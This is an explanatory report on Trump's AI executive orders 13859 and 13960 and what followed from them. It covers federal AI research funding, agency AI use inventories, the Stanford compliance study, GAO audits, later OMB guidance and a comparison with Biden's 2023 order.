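The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its own progress report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), on February 26, 2020, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020). The report's epigraph, credited to "President Donald J. Trump, February 11, 2019", is a sentence from the first section of the executive order, so OSTP presented text from the signed order as a quotation from Trump.

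Kratsios and Parker, who signed the report's opening letter, listed several firsts, including the NIST plan, the draft regulatory principles and a count of AI research spending by agency. Some other items were less new. In June 2019 the administration updated the research plan it inherited from Obama, keeping all seven 2016 strategies and adding an eighth, on partnerships with companies and others outside the government. OSTP's timeline of actions to "advance" the initiative starts with the May 2018 summit and a July 2018 budget memo, which both predate it.

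Progress on data was slow. OMB was due to request public suggestions in May 2019 but did so in July. OSTP cited a set of highway research data as an example of the follow-up. Two agencies were still studying privacy techniques that would let outsiders use the data remotely.

### Did the money follow?

The most common criticism on the day of signing, which R. David Edelman shared, was that the order provided no new funding. Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told O'Brien that American research was still ahead but that other countries, especially China, were investing much more aggressively. Kate Crawford of New York University's AI Now Institute had a broader objection. "AI policy isn't an autonomous vehicle," she said, meaning that it needed a detailed plan to guide it.

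The administration replied, correctly, that appropriating money was up to Congress. But Trump could have announced how much he would ask for in his annual budget request. He did so a year later, when the White House's *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries* promised to double nondefense AI research by 2022.

In response to the order, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, made the first agency-by-agency count of AI R&D spending. It left out the Defense Department and DARPA, whose figures were not available. Earlier totals were not comparable, so nobody can say exactly how much spending rose after the order. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* warns readers to compare its numbers only with one another.

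The administration requested $973.5 million for nondefense AI research in fiscal 2020. The request went to Congress only a month after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to have shaped it much. *Why we need to invest more in AI*, an opinion piece in The Hill, called the amount "not enough". Agencies ended up with an estimated $1.118 billion, about 15 percent more than Trump had requested, according to AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020).

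The next budget request, for fiscal 2021, was a better test. Trump asked for $1.503 billion for nonmilitary AI research, 34 percent more than agencies had received the year before. More than $850 million was for the National Science Foundation. About $590 million of the $1.503 billion was for AI work within other fields, such as robotics, so the total depends partly on what agencies chose to count. Military research was additional, with $459 million for DARPA and $290 million for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

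Congress provided roughly what Trump requested. FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies* puts the enacted figure for fiscal 2021 at $1.5 billion and Biden's request for 2022 at $1.7 billion. This final request, made after Trump left office, was below the roughly $1.95 billion needed to meet his target of doubling the 2020 baseline.

Brynjolfsson and Edelman were therefore right about the order but too pessimistic about what followed. Civilian AI research grew by about half in two budgets, measured from the first request. It is unclear how much of that growth the order caused, since lawmakers exceeded the first request without any instruction from Trump and interest in AI was growing everywhere. The order's most certain contribution was the yearly count, which let outsiders check Trump's promise.

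Some of the money went to the National AI Research Institutes, a new kind of university-based research center. In August 2020 the National Science Foundation and the Agriculture Department announced the first seven, which were to receive $140 million over five years. Trump had not mentioned institutes in the 2019 order, but OSTP counted them among the results of the initiative. The program continued after he left office, and by late 2024 agencies had funded 25 institutes, according to NITRD's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*.

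### From order to statute

Congress wrote parts of the initiative into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act was one division of the annual defense bill, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode him, and it became law on January 1, 2021.

The act authorized the research institutes and required regular reporting of AI research spending. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) cites it as one of the laws that require the report. The totals have become larger and harder to compare. From fiscal 2023 they include Defense Department figures, as GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) noted. With those figures included, NITRD lists $3.1 billion spent in fiscal 2023 and $3.3 billion requested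 for 2025, Biden's last request. Trump requested $2.8 billion for 2026. If the two requests cover the same agencies, Trump's was about 15 percent smaller.

### The order's status in 2026

Executive Order 13859 appears to still be in force in December 2026. Biden left it in place, and there is no sign that any other president has revoked it. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

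Little of the 2019 order still has any practical effect. Its tasks with deadlines expired years ago, and the remaining duties are mostly weak obligations, such as considering AI a priority in research budgets and fellowships. Revoking the order would not end the yearly spending reports, because Congress now requires them.

The order's vocabulary is also out of date. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The NITRD website now lists the working group that coordinates federal AI research as the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group, "formed in 2018". The name change does not by itself alter what the 2019 order requires.

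## Executive Order 13960 and AI used by federal agencies

Trump signed his second AI order on December 3, 2020, seven weeks before he left office. It dealt with the government's own use of AI, which OMB had left out of its memo on regulation two weeks earlier. In the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), he told agencies that they "shall adhere" to nine principles when they design, develop, buy or use AI. In plain words, agencies must:

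1. obey the law, including privacy and civil rights law, and respect "our Nation's values"
2. look for uses whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and whose risks they can assess and manage
3. use each system for the kind of task its developers trained it to do, and make sure it is accurate and reliable
4. protect systems against weaknesses, manipulation and attack
5. make sure that experts, users and others can understand well enough how a system works and what it produces
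6. give named people responsibility for each system, and keep records of its design, inputs and outputs
7. test systems regularly, and keep a way to override them or switch them off
8. tell Congress and the public about their use of AI
9. enforce safeguards, audit them, and train the staff involved

Several principles come with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent practicable". Trump left the details to OMB, which had 180 days to post a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write.

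The order applies to most civilian agencies. Trump exempted the Defense Department, agencies that work wholly in intelligence, and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Agencies have to count old and new AI systems, whether they built or bought them, including AI inside larger software.

The order exempts three kinds of AI. Defense and national security systems are exempt because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted their own principles earlier in 2020. Research is also exempt, although the order's principles should inform research aimed at future government use. The third exemption covers AI inside "common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation systems". This exemption probably seemed harmless in 2020, before chatbots became common commercial products.

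### From list to repair

To help put the principles into practice, Trump required each agency to compile a yearly inventory of its AI uses and check those uses against the principles. The Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agencies' senior technology officials, first had to set the criteria and format for the inventories. The table gives the latest date for each step, assuming everyone took all the time the order allowed.

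| Step | Who | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Name an official responsible for the principles | Each agency | January 2, 2021 |
| Publish criteria for the inventories | Chief Information Officers Council | February 1, 2021 |
| Post the roadmap for guidance | OMB | June 1, 2021 |
| Finish the first inventory | Each agency | July 31, 2021 |
| Share it with other agencies | Each agency | September 29, 2021 |
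| Approve plans to fix or retire AI that fails the check | Each agency | November 28, 2021 |
| Publish the inventory | Each agency | November 28, 2021 |
| Try to carry out the plans | Each agency | May 27, 2022 |

Before Trump's term ended on January 20, 2021, agencies had to name their officials, and two other offices had to produce short lists, one of committees that agencies could join and one of programs for moving staff between agencies. Biden's administration inherited the order's other requirements.

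Suppose a benefits agency uses a program that scores claims for signs of fraud and sends the highest-scoring ones to investigators. Executive Order 13960 applies even if a contractor built the program. The agency must first decide whether the program belongs in its inventory of AI uses, which covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses. An official could argue that anything to do with catching fraud is sensitive and therefore exempt.

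Reviewers then compare the program with the order and find two conflicts. The contractor trained it on disability claims, but the agency now also runs it on housing claims, which conflicts with the third principle. Nobody on the staff can explain the scores, which conflicts with the fifth. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, the agency must write a plan to fix the program or retire it, and its own responsible official must approve the plan.

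The agency must then "strive to" carry out the plan within another 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". An agency with no money to retrain the program could probably keep using it past that date without clearly violating the order. The agency must publish the inventory but does not have to publish the review or the plan, so a family whose housing payment stopped might learn that the program exists but not that it had failed a check. The order also gives the family no right to sue.

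### The Stanford study

The council released its criteria in the fall of 2021, at least seven months after the deadline, and told agencies to submit their inventories by March 22, 2022. In November 2022, three Stanford researchers checked what had been done. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went line by line through Trump's two AI orders and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020 to help agencies use AI. They found 45 requirements that they could assess.

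They counted a task with a deadline as implemented if the agency finished it, even late. For duties with no deadline or definite product, they looked for public evidence that strongly suggested compliance. They recorded the result as unknown where agencies did not have to report publicly and nothing else showed whether they had complied.

| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
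|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The total of 12 is 27 percent of the requirements, although the paper's text gives 11 in one place. The original version, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), put the share at "less than 40%". More than half of the requirements were impossible to verify from outside, so neither figure means that agencies ignored the rest.

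The researchers counted the council's criteria and a fellowship track for AI experts as successes under Executive Order 13960, and OMB's roadmap and the publication of inventories as failures. They also looked for the plans on regulating AI required by the 2019 order and found them at 5 of 41 agencies.

The search for inventories covered 220 agencies and sub-agencies. It included the web address where each inventory was supposed to be, a general web search, the agency's own search page and the government's AI website.

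| Group | Agencies | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| With AI uses that earlier research had found | 49 | 23 | 47% |

The last row is the fairest test because it covers agencies with a known use of AI, which had no excuse for not filing. Many small agencies may have had no AI to list, and neither Trump nor the council had made clear whether they needed to file anything. Timing does not explain the missing inventories either. The order allowed agencies 120 days after March 22 to publish, so the inventories should have been public by July 20, months before the search.

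Agencies' public disclosures also had gaps. The Internal Revenue Service used machine learning to detect tax refund fraud, but neither it nor the Treasury Department had posted an inventory. The Social Security Administration posted an inventory of five uses but left out its antifraud software, which it may not have fully deployed. The Department of Homeland Security omitted a face recognition system for travelers that had its own public website.

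Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They also considered whether agencies take an order less seriously when a president signs it shortly before leaving office. The study cannot separate these causes. Agencies complied better with the 2019 order than with the 2020 one, which fits the lame-duck explanation, but they also had almost two more years to carry it out.

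The government came closest to replying to the study in 2023, when it answered questions from reporters. In FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, an OMB spokesperson said officials were working with agencies to "address issues with reporting" and that small agencies were taking part for the first time. The spokesperson also clarified that an agency with no AI must post a statement saying so. By then, eight agencies, including Treasury, Education and Transportation, had posted an inventory or an explanation since the Stanford paper came out, though the researchers did not claim to have caused this.

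### More inventories, and longer ones

Congress made the inventories a legal requirement in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defense bill. The act requires OMB to make agencies compile, share and publish inventories for five years, starting in February 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

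In December 2023, GAO reported that the inventories of 23 civilian agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Although compliance had improved, some inventories still had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and GAO told 15 agencies to correct theirs. It also found that OMB had still not issued the required guidance on buying and using AI. For three years, agencies were supposed to check their systems against nine broad principles with no detailed government-wide policy on how to apply them.

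OMB issued that guidance, memo M-24-10, in March 2024, after Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Biden's order also required yearly inventories. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* describes its list under the new rules as significantly larger and more detailed than the 2023 list. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the implementation of federal AI leadership and compliance mandates*, a follow-up study with data up to October 2024, found that agencies and the White House had significantly improved on their earlier record.

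Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. Agencies must still list their AI uses every year. For "high-impact" uses, they must also test the system in advance, assess its likely effects and monitor it. Where appropriate, people it harms must have access to human review and a chance to appeal. If a high-impact system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop using it, unless its chief AI officer waives the requirement. The hypothetical fraud program would probably count as high-impact, so its owners would have to do more than "strive to" fix it.

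OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) closed other gaps in reporting. Agencies may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. They must confirm whether they use any of 20 common kinds of AI, including the word-processing and map tools that Trump had exempted in 2020. They can report these common kinds together. M-25-21 also applies to independent regulators. For example, the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the memo and the AI in Government Act, but not Trump's order.

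The latest consolidated inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). OMB published it on April 14, 2026, and agencies had deployed or piloted about half of the uses (1,818), as reported in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026).

Both outlets put the 2024 total at 1,757, which makes the increase 105 percent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for 2024, which would make it 69 percent. The 1,757 figure may come from an earlier version of the 2024 list.

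Some of the growth probably reflects better reporting. When FedScoop asked whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting more of it, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution replied, "It’s probably both and also NASA." NASA listed 425 uses, up roughly 2,260 percent, which implies about 18 the year before. It accounts for 22 to 28 percent of the government's increase, depending on which 2024 total is right.

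### Did Biden copy Trump?

Biden's order overlaps with both of Trump's. Like Executive Order 13859, it promoted research, training, technical standards and American leadership. Like Executive Order 13960, it set out principles for agencies, stressed privacy and civil rights, and required an inventory. Its definition of an agency excluded the same independent regulators. Some of these shared elements date back to recommendations that Obama's staff left in 2016.

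Trump's Executive Order 13960 (2020) opens with the statement that AI "promises to drive the growth of the United States economy", while Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril".

Much of what Biden added concerned private companies and their most powerful models. He defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or evading human control. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming such models, or deliberately attacking them to find flaws. Neither of Trump's orders had anything comparable. Biden also called for ways to label AI-generated content, for workers to have a say through collective bargaining,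 and for action against discrimination that AI makes worse.

Biden's order was also much longer. GAO counted over 100 requirements for agencies in it, while the Stanford researchers counted 40 in Trump's two orders combined, including one not yet due at the time of their assessment. The counting methods may differ, but the gap is large. It is fair to say that Biden echoed Trump on how agencies should use AI and on research and training, but not in the rest of the order, including the parts on powerful models.

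### Still in force

Executive Order 13960 appears to remain in effect as of December 2026. GAO listed the order's yearly inventory and review among agencies' current duties as of July 2025. Under M-25-21, a council of agencies' chief AI officers is supposed to advance the order's principles. OMB cited the order, along with the 2022 act and M-25-21, as a basis for the latest inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), a web page with files that the agency updated as recently as May 2026, does the same.

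Even if Trump revoked the order today, agencies would still have to publish inventories, because the Advancing American AI Act and the OMB memo both require them. The act's five-year requirement expires in early 2028, while Trump's order has no end date. Unless Congress extends the act, the yearly inventories would then depend on the order and the memo, and a president could withdraw both.
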